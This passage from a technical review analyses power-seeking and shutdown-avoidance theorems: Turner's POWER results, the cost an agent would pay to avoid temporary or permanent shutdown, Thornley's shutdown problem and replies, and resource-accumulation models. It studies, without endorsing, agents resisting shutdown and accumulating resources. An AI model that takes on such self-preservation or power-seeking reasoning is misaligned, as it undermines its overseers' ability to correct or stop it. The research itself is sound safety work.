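
Under R′, the agent can go right and copy whatever it would have done on the left under R, for the same rewards at the same times. Going right under R′ is therefore worth at least as much as going left under R. If it goes left under R′, it can copy only some of what it could have done on the right under R, so going left is now worth at most what going right was worth before. Putting these together:

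right under R′ ≥ left under R > right under R ≥ left under R′.

Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner in the same orbit that favours right, and no two left-favouring functions share a partner. Off doesn't affect the argument, because the swap doesn't change its reward.

The argument works at any discount factor γ because the copied path visits the matching states at the same times, so discounting affects both paths equally.

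The matching has to be a swap, in which each state either trades places with one other state or stays where it is. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives an example where a matching that isn't a swap fails. Option A makes 0, 5 and 10 visits to three states, and option B makes 10, 0 and 5. If one state has a reward of 1 and the others 0, A is better for two of the three choices of that state. Yet the two options look equally good under the matching, because moving each of A's numbers along by one place, and the last to the front, gives B.

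### Results that hold at every discount factor

Proposition 6.6 applies the permutation argument to states. Suppose the visit distributions available from state s include a copy of every visit distribution from s′ that is uniquely best for some reward function at some γ. Then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions of bounded rewards, at every γ from 0 to 1. In the example, this puts R1 ahead of L1, and both ahead of Off.

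Proposition 6.9 applies it to actions. Suppose that what the agent can do after action a includes a copy of what it can do after action a′. For most reward distributions:

- a leads to at least as much POWER as a′, provided the agent can't return to its present state after a′;
- a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′, provided a and a′ are the only ways to reach the states they lead to.

Going right and going left in the example meet both conditions. Under both propositions, the tendency is strict if the larger set contains an extra option that is uniquely best for some reward function, such as going to R2 and staying there. The reverse claim then fails at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, so some orbits have a majority for going right, though others may still be evenly split.

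The drawback is that the copy must match step by step. An agent that goes to Off stays there, but one that goes right first passes through R0 and can't stay there. No path on the right is a copy of going to Off, so Proposition 6.9 can't be used to compare the two actions, even though the right side has more options. The proposition would apply if the agent could stay in R0.

Turner and colleagues suggest that the proposition explains why a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase immediately, since breaking it reduces what the robot can do later. But they say the symmetries it requires are hard to satisfy, and they use different theorems for the environments common in reinforcement learning.

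### Results for average reward

An agent's average reward depends only on its recurrent state distribution, which is the share of time it spends in each state in the long run, and not on how it gets there. From Hub, an agent that maximises average reward can end up staying in Off, L1, R1 or R2, or splitting its time equally between L1 and L2 or between R1 and R2. Splitting its time between R1 and R2 is never strictly best, because staying in the better of the two is at least as good.

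This makes copies much easier to find. Staying in R1 is a copy of staying in Off, because the step spent in R0 no longer counts. The permutation argument then only has to swap the rewards of Off and R1. If Off was the uniquely best place to end up before the swap, R1 is uniquely best after it.

Proposition 6.12 compares the POWER of two states, s and s′, at γ = 1. Some of the recurrent state distributions available from s′ are each uniquely best for some reward function. If the distributions available from s include a copy of all of these, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most reward distributions.

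Theorem 6.13 is about where average-optimal policies end up. If one set of recurrent state distributions contains a copy of another, the larger set is at least as likely to contain an optimal one, for most reward distributions. The theorem also requires that neither set shares any states with the agent's other long-run options, apart from options that are never uniquely best. Without this condition, swapping rewards between the smaller set and its copy could change the value of those other options too.

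Corollary 6.14 is about states the agent can stay in forever, which Turner and colleagues call 1-cycles. If the agent can reach at least two of them, then for most reward distributions an average-optimal policy is at least as likely to end up elsewhere as in any given one of them. If it can reach a third, the reverse claim is false.

| Result | What it compares | Time criterion | What one side must copy |
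|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | POWER of two states | Any γ from 0 to 1 | Visit distributions |
| Proposition 6.9 | POWER and optimality probability of two actions | Any γ from 0 to 1 | Visit distributions |
| Proposition 6.12 | POWER of two states | Limit γ = 1 | Recurrent state distributions |
| Theorem 6.13 | Two sets of long-run outcomes | Average reward | Recurrent state distributions |
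| Corollary 6.14 | One 1-cycle and all other outcomes | Average reward | A single 1-cycle |

### Shutdown and Pac-Man

The argument about shutdown uses Corollary 6.14. If shutdown is a single terminal state and the agent could stay forever in at least two other states, average-optimal policies tend to end up somewhere other than shutdown. Because an agent can't leave a terminal state, it can end up elsewhere only if it never enters shutdown. An agent can leave an ordinary 1-cycle, such as a robot standing still in the middle of a room. By the corollary, the robot tends not to stay there forever, but it may still pass through.

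Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but dropping the usual score. In the position they consider, if the player goes left, a ghost catches them and the game stays on a final screen forever. Other directions leave thousands of other long-run outcomes available, so average-optimal policies tend not to go left, even though most of the reward functions don't resemble the real score.

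Proposition 6.9 can't replace the corollary here because it would need a copy of immediate death, which means another state that the player can reach in one step and then stay in forever. Standing still doesn't provide such a state in a game where the ghosts keep moving, because the state changes as they move.

The Pac-Man result is also narrower than it may sound. Each final screen shows where everything was when the game ended, so different deaths lead to different terminal states. Many of the outcomes that outnumber dying now may therefore be ways of dying later. Similarly, if a model has one shutdown state for each way the world might look when the agent is switched off, Corollary 6.14 applies to each state separately but not to all of them together. Showing that agents tend to avoid shutdown altogether would require Theorem 6.13 and a copy of the whole set of shutdown states among the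 other outcomes.

An early blog post had already stated the restriction on time. TurnTrout (2019), in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, said that most agents stay alive in Pac-Man and prolong games of Tic-Tac-Toe only in the limit as γ approaches 1. (TurnTrout is Turner's online name.)

### From average reward to discount factors near 1

There are two bridges from average reward back to discounting, one for POWER and one for optimality.

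The first is Lemma 5.3, which shows that POWER changes continuously with γ, up to and including γ = 1. If one action leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1 under some reward distribution, it also does so at every γ close enough to 1. But this only compares the POWER of the next states, and an agent may have no reason to choose the state with more.

The final version of the paper left the connection for optimality to future work. This connection is hard to establish because wasteful policies, like W in the earlier example, can be average-optimal. Turner's thesis establishes most of it by comparing average optimality with Blackwell optimality.

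Every Blackwell-optimal policy is average-optimal, so a set of long-run outcomes is at least as likely to contain an average-optimal one as a Blackwell-optimal one. The two probabilities can differ only if long-run outcomes tie for the highest gain. A tie requires the rewards to satisfy an exact equation, which happens with probability 0 if we draw them from a continuous distribution. Turner concludes in his thesis that the two probabilities are equal for every continuous distribution of rewards. An orbit has only finitely many members, so almost every orbit contains no ties. In those orbits, Theorem 6.13 also holds for Blackwell-optimal policies.

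The exceptions are easy to construct. Suppose an agent at Start can go directly to Off, or walk through Hall 1 and Hall 2 and then choose between two other terminal states, A and B. One of these six states has a reward of 0 and the others have a reward of 1, which gives an orbit of six reward functions:

| State with reward 0 | Average reward | Blackwell optimality, or any γ between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
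| Off | Take the halls | Take the halls |
| Hall 1 | Tie | Go to Off |
| Hall 2 | Tie | Go to Off |
| A, B or Start | Tie | Tie |

Under average reward, one reward function favours the halls and none favours Off, as Corollary 6.14 predicts. Under Blackwell optimality, two favour Off and one favours the halls. Turner's thesis gives another example in which the two criteria lead to different majorities within an orbit.

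For almost every orbit, the result also holds for discount factors close enough to 1. An orbit is a finite list of problems, so it has a single threshold below 1, above which the count is the same as under average reward. The threshold depends on the orbit, so this doesn't give a single γ that works for all of them.

### What can go wrong at a fixed discount factor

In the example with two halls, Corollary 6.14 is false if we replace average reward with any fixed γ between 0 and 1, because the orbit in the table has a majority for Off. An orbit can have such a majority even without exact ties.

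The rewards 0, 1, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.04 can be assigned to the six states in 720 ways. At γ = 0.9, going to Off is the only optimal choice in 400 of these assignments, and taking the halls is the only optimal choice in the other 320. The agent prefers Off whenever the 0 is in one of the halls, because avoiding one bad step matters more than ending up in a slightly better state.

At γ = 0.999, the agent goes to Off only if Off has a higher reward than both A and B. This is true for 240 assignments, and under the other 480 the agent goes to the halls. At γ = 0.9, it goes to Off under most assignments. Slightly changing the six rewards doesn't alter the counts at either γ, so orbits where most assignments send the agent to Off at γ = 0.9 have a positive probability under many continuous distributions.

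For some reward distributions, discounting agents still tend to avoid Off at every positive γ, even though this tendency fails in some orbits. For example, if the rewards in the same environment are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, Off is optimal with probability 1/2 − γ²/6, which is below one half for every positive γ and equals 36.5% at γ = 0.9.

No general theorem gives the conditions under which the average-reward conclusion holds at a given γ below 1. Proposition 6.9 gives one sufficient condition, but it requires step-by-step copies. Lemma 5.3 and the results in the thesis apply when γ is close enough to 1, but they don't specify how close. Extrapolating from their theorems, Turner and colleagues conjecture in their discussion that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

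### Instrumental convergence in the 2020 version

The earlier version of the paper derives exact probabilities by assuming much more about the rewards, which must be independent draws from the same continuous distribution. It also requires a deterministic environment.

Suppose that every policy worth considering ends in a 1-cycle. As γ approaches 1, the agent ends up in whichever reachable 1-cycle has the highest reward, and each is equally likely to be the best. The probability that a group of these 1-cycles contains the optimal one is therefore the group's share of the total. Turner and colleagues apply this to a small grid from a standard AI textbook, with eleven states that the agent can stay in. If one of them represents shutdown, Blackwell-optimal policies avoid it for 10/11 of reward functions. (The threshold of 10/11 for Q and S is unrelated.) The result holds however complicated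 it is to avoid shutdown, because the steps along the way don't matter in the limit.

The permutation argument also gives this figure. Swapping shutdown with each of the ten other states gives every reward function that favours shutdown ten partners that favour something else. Turner's thesis proves that if rewards are independent and identically distributed and the partners never overlap, n such swaps guarantee a probability of at least n/(n+1) that the reward function favours something else. The final version of the paper had raised the question of whether more swaps make the tendency stronger, and in this setting they guarantee a higher minimum probability.

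The 2020 version defines instrumental convergence as existing downstream of a state if, at some later fork and for some γ from 0 to 1, one next state is more likely to be optimal than another. This happens exactly when the optimality probability of some visit distribution changes with γ (Theorem 14).

The proof starts from an agent with γ close to 0, which moves to the neighbouring state with the highest reward. Each neighbour is equally likely to have the highest reward, so all the options at a fork are equally likely to be optimal at γ = 0. Hence there is no instrumental convergence for a completely short-sighted agent (Corollary 16). If one option is more likely to be optimal than another at a higher γ, the probabilities must have changed as γ increased. Conversely, if a path's probability of being optimal changes with γ, the probabilities at one of the forks along it must change too,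 so they can't stay equal.

For example, suppose an agent can go up to a terminal state, or right to a state that leads to two other terminal states. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, going up is optimal with probability (3−γ)/6. This probability is 1/2 at γ = 0 and falls to 1/3 as γ approaches 1, so going right is instrumentally convergent.

Theorem 14 needs continuous rewards. If each reward in this example is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and tied paths share their probability equally, going up has a 10/24 probability of being optimal at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Going right is more likely to be optimal, even though the probabilities don't change with γ over that range.

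By Corollary 15, instrumental convergence exists only if some reward function makes the optimal policy shift with γ, as described earlier. Suppose a fork leads directly to a shutdown state and ten other terminal states. Each is optimal with probability 1/11 at every γ, so there is no instrumental convergence by this definition. Yet the agent avoids shutdown for 10/11 of reward functions, even at γ = 0. The definition compares next states one at a time, while 10/11 is the combined probability of the ten other states.

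Instrumental convergence can also depend on which continuous distribution the rewards come from. Suppose an agent chooses between a terminal state one step away and another reached through a hall. With uniform rewards, each choice is optimal with probability 1/2 at every γ. But if high rewards are more common, so that a reward is below x with probability x², the direct route is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ(1−γ)/9. This probability is slightly above 1/2 at every γ between 0 and 1 and highest at γ = 0.5, but it equals 1/2 at γ = 0 and in the limit γ = 1. Theorems about only these two limits would not show this tendency. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their 2020 results connect power-seeking to instrumental convergence only in those limits.

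### When gaining POWER is a detour

Optimal policies don't necessarily seek POWER, even though POWER is an average of optimal values. TurnTrout gives a counterexample suggested by Rohin Shah. A person can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third. They can still go to college after trade school, so trade school leaves all three careers open. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, two thirds of people should go straight to college.

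The final version of the paper proves this. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the option that corresponds to trade school has a POWER of 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three draws, and is optimal with probability 1/3. The option that corresponds to college has a lower POWER, 2/3, but is optimal with probability 2/3. POWER averages how well an agent could do after reaching a state, including for goals that it could have pursued by a shorter route.

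The two measures agree at a fork whose branches lead to sets of long-run outcomes that don't overlap. If one set contains a copy of the other, the branch with the larger set tends to offer more POWER (Proposition 6.12) and to be average-optimal (Theorem 6.13). Turner and colleagues think such forks are fairly common where actions are irreversible. Elsewhere, Theorem 6.13 establishes where an average-optimal agent tends to end up, but not which actions it takes to get there.

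### Finite environments and optimal policies

All of these theorems apply to finite MDPs in which the agent always knows the current state. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold for agents that see only part of their environment, but they don't prove it. They also note that irregular chance events can prevent one set of outcomes from being an exact copy of another, and they leave near-copies to future work.

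They expect the assumption of optimality to be a serious limitation in practice, because trained systems rarely follow optimal policies. POWER can also be misleading for an agent that isn't optimal. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say that someone who doesn't know the winning numbers has the power to win.

An appendix gives a more formal example. One branch leads to two terminal states that are easy to find. The other leads to three, but two of those can each be reached only by one specific action out of 10 to the power 10¹⁰. The second branch tends to have more POWER by the usual definition, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two hidden states. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, which replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best one the agent has learned. By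 that measure, the first branch gives the agent more power.

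## How do delay and reversibility change the incentive to gain power?

The average-reward theorems don't account for how long an agent takes to reach its options. A discounting agent gives less weight to options that take longer to reach, and in a simple environment we can calculate exactly how much less.

### The chance that staying on is optimal

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which takes it to a terminal state called Off, or stay on. If it stays on, it passes through k intermediate states and then settles forever in the best of n end states. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

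Let x be the reward in Off, h₁ to hₖ the rewards in the intermediate states, and M the highest reward among the end states. If we count from the first step after the choice and multiply the discounted totals by 1−γ, shutting down is worth x and staying on is worth

Y = (1−γ)(h₁ + γh₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹hₖ) + γᵏM.

The weights on these rewards sum to 1, so Y lies between 0 and 1. Because x is uniform, the chance that x is below any number y in that range is y itself. The probability that staying on is optimal is therefore the expected value of Y. Each intermediate reward has an expected value of 1/2 and M has an expected value of n/(n+1), which gives

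P(staying on is optimal) = (1 − γᵏ)/2 + γᵏ × n/(n+1).

With n = 10, the probabilities are:

| Intermediate steps | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Limit γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| k = 1 | 0.500 | 0.868 | 0.905 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| k = 10 | 0.500 | 0.643 | 0.870 | 0.905 | 0.909 |
| k = 100 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.870 | 0.909 |

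The discount factor does not matter when there are no intermediate steps, as at the earlier fork with eleven terminal states. With intermediate steps, the tendency to stay on falls towards 1/2 as the delay grows. Its excess over 1/2 halves after about 7 steps at γ = 0.9, 69 steps at γ = 0.99 and 693 steps at γ = 0.999.

The limit of 10/11 is the figure that Turner and colleagues found for their grid, where it holds however complicated it is to avoid shutdown. At a fixed γ, complexity does matter if it takes time. If the agent needs 100 steps to reach its other options, the figure at γ = 0.99 is 65%. (The formula doesn't apply exactly to the grid, where the states are at different distances.)

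They also noted that adding terminal states pushes the figure towards 1. With discounting, however, it approaches only (1 + γᵏ)/2, no matter how many terminal states are added. For k = 100 steps at γ = 0.99, that limit is about 68%.

Delay has this effect only if it applies to one option and not the other. Suppose the agent passes through the same 100 states whether or not it will be shut down at the end, and can disable its off-switch at the last moment. The rewards from those states are the same either way, so they don't affect the choice, and staying on is optimal with probability 10/11 at every positive γ.

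With uniform rewards, the probability never drops below 1/2, but with other distributions it can. Suppose a reward is below x with probability x², which makes high rewards more common and the average reward 2/3. With 1,000 intermediate states and γ = 0.99, staying on is worth a weighted average of many rewards, so its value will be close to 2/3. The reward in Off exceeds 2/3 with probability 5/9, so the agent shuts down for about 56% of reward functions. A Blackwell-optimal agent in the same environment still stays on for 10/11 of them.

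### How delay changes POWER

The same formula gives the POWER that the agent's starting state would have if Off were not an option. Turner and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 4. If each state in a chain leads only to the next, the POWER of the first state is

(1 − γᵏ) × (expected reward of a state) + γᵏ × (POWER of the state k steps later).

The lowest POWER that any state can have is the expected reward of a state. A state has this minimum when only one future is possible, as after shutdown. If a state's many options come only after a long wait, its POWER is therefore close to that of shutdown.

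*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's thesis, extends the result to states whose rewards have different distributions. The first term becomes the discounted sum of the expected rewards along the chain, multiplied by 1−γ. (The printed formula omits this factor, but the remark after it is correct only if the factor is included.) In this version, waiting can raise POWER if the states along the way are likely to give more reward than the later options.

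Delay can also change which of two states has more POWER. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent in the first state has to wait one step before choosing among three terminal states, while an agent in the second can choose between two terminal states immediately. With uniform rewards, the first state's POWER is 1/2 + γ/4 and the second's is 2/3, so the first has more POWER only when γ is above 2/3.

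An agent's choice between these two states also depends on γ. When γ is small, going to the second state is optimal slightly more than half the time. A Blackwell-optimal agent goes to the first state with probability 3/5, because that state leads to three of the five terminal states.

Greater patience can also reduce POWER. In another of the paper's examples, the agent chooses between two states at the first step and among three at the second, then always ends up in the same place. With uniform rewards, its POWER is 0.67 when γ is near 0, 0.54 at γ = 0.9, and 0.5 in the limit as γ approaches 1.

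The thesis states that the order of states by POWER stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. Its proof relies only on POWER being Lipschitz continuous in γ, which limits how fast POWER can change. That alone would still allow two states to swap order infinitely often as γ approaches 1. The conclusion does hold for uniform rewards, because POWER then consists of finitely many pieces, each a ratio of polynomials in γ.

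### When the agent can always go back

At γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce an outcome's value, so POWER depends only on which long-run outcomes the agent can still reach. If the agent can get from state s to state s′ with certainty, then s has at least as much POWER as s′, because the agent could go to s′ and then act as if it had started there.

At γ = 1, an agent in a deterministic environment can keep or lose POWER but can't gain it. Turner and colleagues show that it loses POWER exactly when it can no longer reach a cycle that it could reach before. In a stochastic environment, an agent can gain POWER by chance. If a state leads with equal probability to a high-POWER state or a low-POWER state, its POWER is halfway between theirs, so the agent gains POWER if it lands in the high-POWER state.

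If the agent can get from any state to any other, the argument works in both directions, and the thesis concludes that every state has the same POWER at γ = 1. Averaging therefore removes differences in POWER when the agent can always go back, but when choices are permanent, it stops delay from weakening the agent's incentive to keep its options open.

The 2020 paper illustrates the second effect with a use for POWER. An agent periodically receives a new task, drawn from a known distribution, and has as much free time as it needs between tasks. It should spend that time moving to the state with the highest average optimal value. For a discounting robot in a warehouse, this might be a spot near the middle, where it can start most jobs quickly. If only the long-run average reward on the next task counts, the robot can wait anywhere.

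For γ below 1, Turner and colleagues show that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between b and c, their POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). This is because an agent in the state with less POWER can move to the other in one step, and that step has a weight of 1 − γ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. By the same reasoning, if each journey takes d steps, the difference is at most (c − b)(1 − γᵈ).

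### Shutdown that someone can undo

These results suggest that an agent has less reason to resist a temporary shutdown than a permanent one. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step while it is on and 0 while it is off. After d steps off, someone restarts it in the same state and with the same rewards. The table gives the largest one-time loss of reward the agent would accept, at the moment the shutdown would begin, to avoid being shut down.

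| Length of shutdown | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | Blackwell optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 6.5 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 100 steps | 10.0 | 63.4 | 100 |
| Forever | 10 | 100 | Any finite cost |

Whether a shutdown is permanent or lasts 100 steps hardly changes the behaviour of an agent with γ = 0.9, but it makes a great difference to a Blackwell-optimal agent, which would give up any finite amount of reward to avoid permanent shutdown.

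An average-reward agent would do the same if the shutdown were permanent. If the shutdown is temporary, resisting and complying are both average-optimal, because neither the rewards lost during the shutdown nor those lost by resisting affect the agent's long-run average.

This indifference depends on the restart being certain. With a 1% chance that nobody ever restarts the agent, a shutdown lowers its expected gain by 1%, so it would again accept any finite one-off loss of reward to avoid it. For an agent with γ = 0.99, the same risk only raises the largest loss it would accept to avoid a ten-step shutdown from 9.6 to 10.5.

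Repeated shutdowns also matter under averaging. If operators switch the agent off for a third of every day, its gain is 2/3 instead of 1, so it has a strong incentive to stop the shutdowns permanently.

The calculation also assumes that the agent has the same goals after the restart. If its operators change its reward function during the shutdown, it may never pursue the original one again. The shutdown is then closer to a permanent one when judged by the original rewards.

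### Accumulation without end

The incentive to gain power can also grow without limit if there is always more to gain. Suppose an agent builds up resources one step at a time and receives nothing while it does so. If it stops after n steps, it receives 1 − 1/(n+1) per step forever.

Stopping after n steps is worth γⁿ × n/(n+1) × 1/(1−γ). Continuing from n to n+1 multiplies this by γ(n+1)²/(n(n+2)), which is above 1 exactly when

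n + 1 < 1/√(1−γ).

The best n is therefore 3 at γ = 0.9, 9 or 10 (a tie) at γ = 0.99, and 31 at γ = 0.999. The best stopping point grows with the square root of 1/(1−γ), so an agent with a horizon a hundred times longer accumulates for about ten times as long.

Under average reward, there is no best n. Stopping after n steps has a gain of n/(n+1), so stopping one step later always has a higher gain, but an agent that never stops receives nothing. There is no Blackwell-optimal policy either, as in the endless corridor described earlier. In the corridor, however, the prize came only once, so every policy had a gain of 0. All policies were therefore optimal under average reward, which made it useless for choosing between them.

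The theorems of Turner and colleagues assume that the MDP has finitely many states, so they don't cover this kind of accumulation, in which each new level of resources is a new state.

If resources are limited, an optimal policy exists again. When the agent can accumulate for at most 1,000 steps, it must use all of them to be optimal under either average reward or Blackwell optimality. A discounting agent uses all 1,000 steps only if γ is at least 0.999999.

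Average reward has an optimum if the choice is reversible, so that the agent can alternate between collecting rewards and building up more resources. At level n, the agent could build with probability 1/(n+1) at each step and collect otherwise. It then spends longer at each successive level, and its average reward approaches 1, the highest possible. This optimum requires accumulating resources forever. A discounting agent stops building at the same levels as before, so there is still no Blackwell-optimal policy.

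### Thornley's theorem about patience

The table of shutdown costs is based on one particular reward function. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves a more general result that doesn't require an MDP or a constant discount factor. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. According to the paper's Third Theorem, more patient agents will sacrifice more to influence whether the button is pressed.

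The theorem uses a number, called a utility, for how well the agent achieves its goals at each step. It has these conditions:

- **Option Set Independence:** the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- **Pareto Indifference:** the agent is indifferent between two histories with the same utilities at every step and the same time of shutdown.
- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
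- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Patience:** take a history with utility i at an earlier step and j at a later one. The agent would give up e at the earlier step to gain ke at the later one. It would not give up le at the later step to gain e at the earlier one.

The proof compares this history with one in which someone presses the button just before the later step. By Completeness, the agent prefers to keep running, prefers to shut down, or is indifferent.

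If continuing to run is at least as good as shutting down, then giving up e for a later gain of ke makes it better still. By Transitivity, the agent would rather lose e and keep running than avoid the loss and be shut down. If shutting down is at least as good as continuing to run, then by the second half of Patience, the agent would forgo an extra e at the earlier step to be shut down at the later one. An agent that is indifferent between running and shutting down has both preferences.

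Thornley describes an agent that discovers facts. It would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and it doesn't care whether it is shut down or runs for one more step without discovering anything. So it will give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step and discover 101 facts then.

An agent that discounts and values each fact equally has this preference whenever γ is above 50/101, or about 0.495. At γ = 0.9 it would give up as many as 90 facts, and at γ = 0.99 as many as 99. If the gain comes m steps after the sacrifice, the agent will accept the trade whenever the gain is more than 1/γᵐ times the sacrifice. At γ = 0.99 and a delay of 100 steps, that ratio is about 2.7.

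Unlike the average-reward theorems, this result applies at any γ above 0, because even a very impatient agent will make some sacrifice for a large enough later gain. A Blackwell-optimal agent meets the Patience condition for every k and l above 1. An average-reward agent whose history never ends doesn't meet it, because a gain or loss at a single step doesn't change its average. Thornley notes that the proof also works when the sacrifices and gains are spread over many steps, and with a permanent gain the same argument covers the average-reward agent too.

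The theorem shows how much an agent would give up to influence the button, but not whether that would be enough to influence it. Thornley considers two reasons why the agent might leave the button alone. Interfering uses time and resources, and the agent's designers may have trained it to dislike interfering. Thornley doubts that we could be confident that this aversion would cover every method of interference, or that it would outweigh an unusually good opportunity. A patient agent will give up more to find a method that its training didn't cover.

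### Replies and a proposed escape

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Thornley's results don't show that it is hard to design an agent that will shut down before it causes a catastrophe. The argument targets the First Theorem, which says that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad objects that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about the outcome may then prefer to shut down. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes also has a reason not to interfere after a request, even if it would otherwise prefer to keep running.

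Both points carry over to the Third Theorem. The theorem still holds if respecting a request adds to the agent's utility, but ignoring the request then becomes another disadvantage of interfering. A patient agent will give up more to keep running, but if it cares about the harm that people warn it of, it also gives more weight to harm in the distant future. Whether it interferes therefore depends on how much it cares about the request and the harm, and the theorem makes no assumption about that. Thornley worries that we can't yet verify how much an agent cares about such things.

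Thornley also suggests making agents less patient, though this would make them somewhat less useful. Another option is to give up Completeness. An agent could have preferences only between histories of the same length, a condition known as POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories). It could then be as patient as we like when comparing histories of the same length. But it would neither prefer a longer history to a shorter one nor be exactly indifferent between them, so the first step of Thornley's proof fails.

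Thorstad describes an attempt by Cullen and colleagues to train agents in this way. The agents move around small grids, collecting coins, and can press a button to make the game last longer. The training aims for two properties:

- **Neutrality** is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each possible game length. It is measured by the entropy of the distribution of lengths.
- **Usefulness** is the number of coins the agent collects, as a share of the most it could expect to collect in a game of that length.

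The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad objects that this makes agents worse at their tasks. In one example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and the longer game lets it collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time. The neutral agent still gets a perfect Usefulness score, because it does as well as possible at whichever length it gets. Thorstad compares this agent to someone who decides not to pay their taxes because they would be better off with the money whether or not they go to jail. Both ignore that their own choice affects which outcome occurs.

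Thorstad says that adding coins to the longer game can make the loss arbitrarily large. This is true of the number of coins lost, but with two possible lengths the agent still collects at least half of the maximum on average. With m possible lengths, only one of which offers many coins, the agent's share of the maximum can fall to about 1/m. The loss is also hard to separate from the purpose of the training. An agent that ignores how its choices affect the game's length will miss some useful opportunities to keep running, but for the same reason it has no incentive to give up coins to avoid being shut down.

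## Can instrumental convergence be shown without assuming a discount factor?

Thornley's theorem about patience does not assume a discount factor, but it still compares what an agent gets at one step with what it gets later. Three other arguments for instrumental convergence also depend on time, though they seem to omit it, because each requires a choice about what counts as an outcome, and that choice involves time. One argument is about collecting resources, another covers almost any way of making decisions, and the third assigns utility only to final outcomes.

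### Resources that pay for themselves

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions, each with finitely many states. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. These actions can use up resources or produce more. Eventually the agent halts, and its utility depends only on the regions' final states, as the sum of their utilities.

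Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, so that every state of that region has the same utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" there as a plan that gives back whatever resources the agent puts in and at some point yields extra. They have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to make but later return it. If the plan uses only resources that would otherwise be idle, they prove that:

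- some optimal strategy takes resources from the region;
- every optimal strategy does so if the extra resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could reach without them;
- every optimal strategy still does so when the agent cares about the region, provided the improvement elsewhere is worth more than the largest difference the region's state can make to its utility.

They illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", where each region is a row of bits. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy and permanently ruins the bit, and one unit of energy turns a 0 into a 1. In their example, an agent wants as many 1s as possible in region A and is indifferent to region H. Each region has three bits, and those in A are all 0. If the agent leaves H alone, it has to burn one bit in A to flip another, so it ends with only one 1. If it burns the three bits in H, it can use that energy to turn all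 three bits in A into 1s.

The proofs hardly depend on how the agent combines utility over time. They require utility to add up across regions, which it also does if the agent sums utility over a fixed number of steps, with or without discounting. But how the agent combines utility over time does affect whether extra resources allow a better result.

Suppose region A is a plot of land. The agent can build a hut there immediately, which gives a reward of 9 per step. Or it can keep the plot empty for 100 steps while it gathers materials from H, then build a tower that gives 10 per step. Neither building can be replaced.

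| How the agent values a history | When it takes the materials and builds the tower |
|---|---|
| Final state only | Always |
| Average reward, in a world that never ends | Always |
| Discounted sum, in a world that never ends | If γ is above about 0.99895 |
| Undiscounted sum over a fixed number of steps | If there are more than 1,000 steps |

Valuing only the final state gives the same ranking as average reward in a world that stays in that state forever, so the original model implicitly uses a very patient time criterion. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, instead restates the model with an undiscounted sum over time, which can lead to a different choice, as it does here in short runs.

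Thorstad's main complaint is that the theorems are unsurprising. On this view, an agent that doesn't care about people won't treat them well, and designers could simply give the region where people live, H, a large weight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have a partial answer to the second point. If the agent gives H any positive weight, however large, it still burns nearly every bit in H or sets it to 1, so inhabitants who wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s lose it. Designers would therefore have to get the agent to value the right things about H, and the model doesn't show how hard that would be.

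### Redirecting a decision by permuting its goal

The resource theorems assume that the agent finds the best possible strategy. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop this assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They describe a decision-maker by the probability that it brings about an outcome in a given set. This probability depends on a parameter, such as a utility function.

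Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A decision-maker is retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every parameter that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. By the same pairing argument as for going left and right, at least as many parameters in every orbit then favour B as favour A. If there are n such permutations, and they never send two A-favouring parameters to the same partner, at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A.

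Turner and Tadepalli consider a version of Pac-Man with three endings: the ghost kills the player, or the player finishes with a cherry or with an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. The table shows how many of these assignments make the player more likely to end with a fruit, more likely to die, or equally likely to do either.

| Decision rule | Fruit | Ghost | Equal |
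|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best ending | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose the worst ending | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random among endings worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
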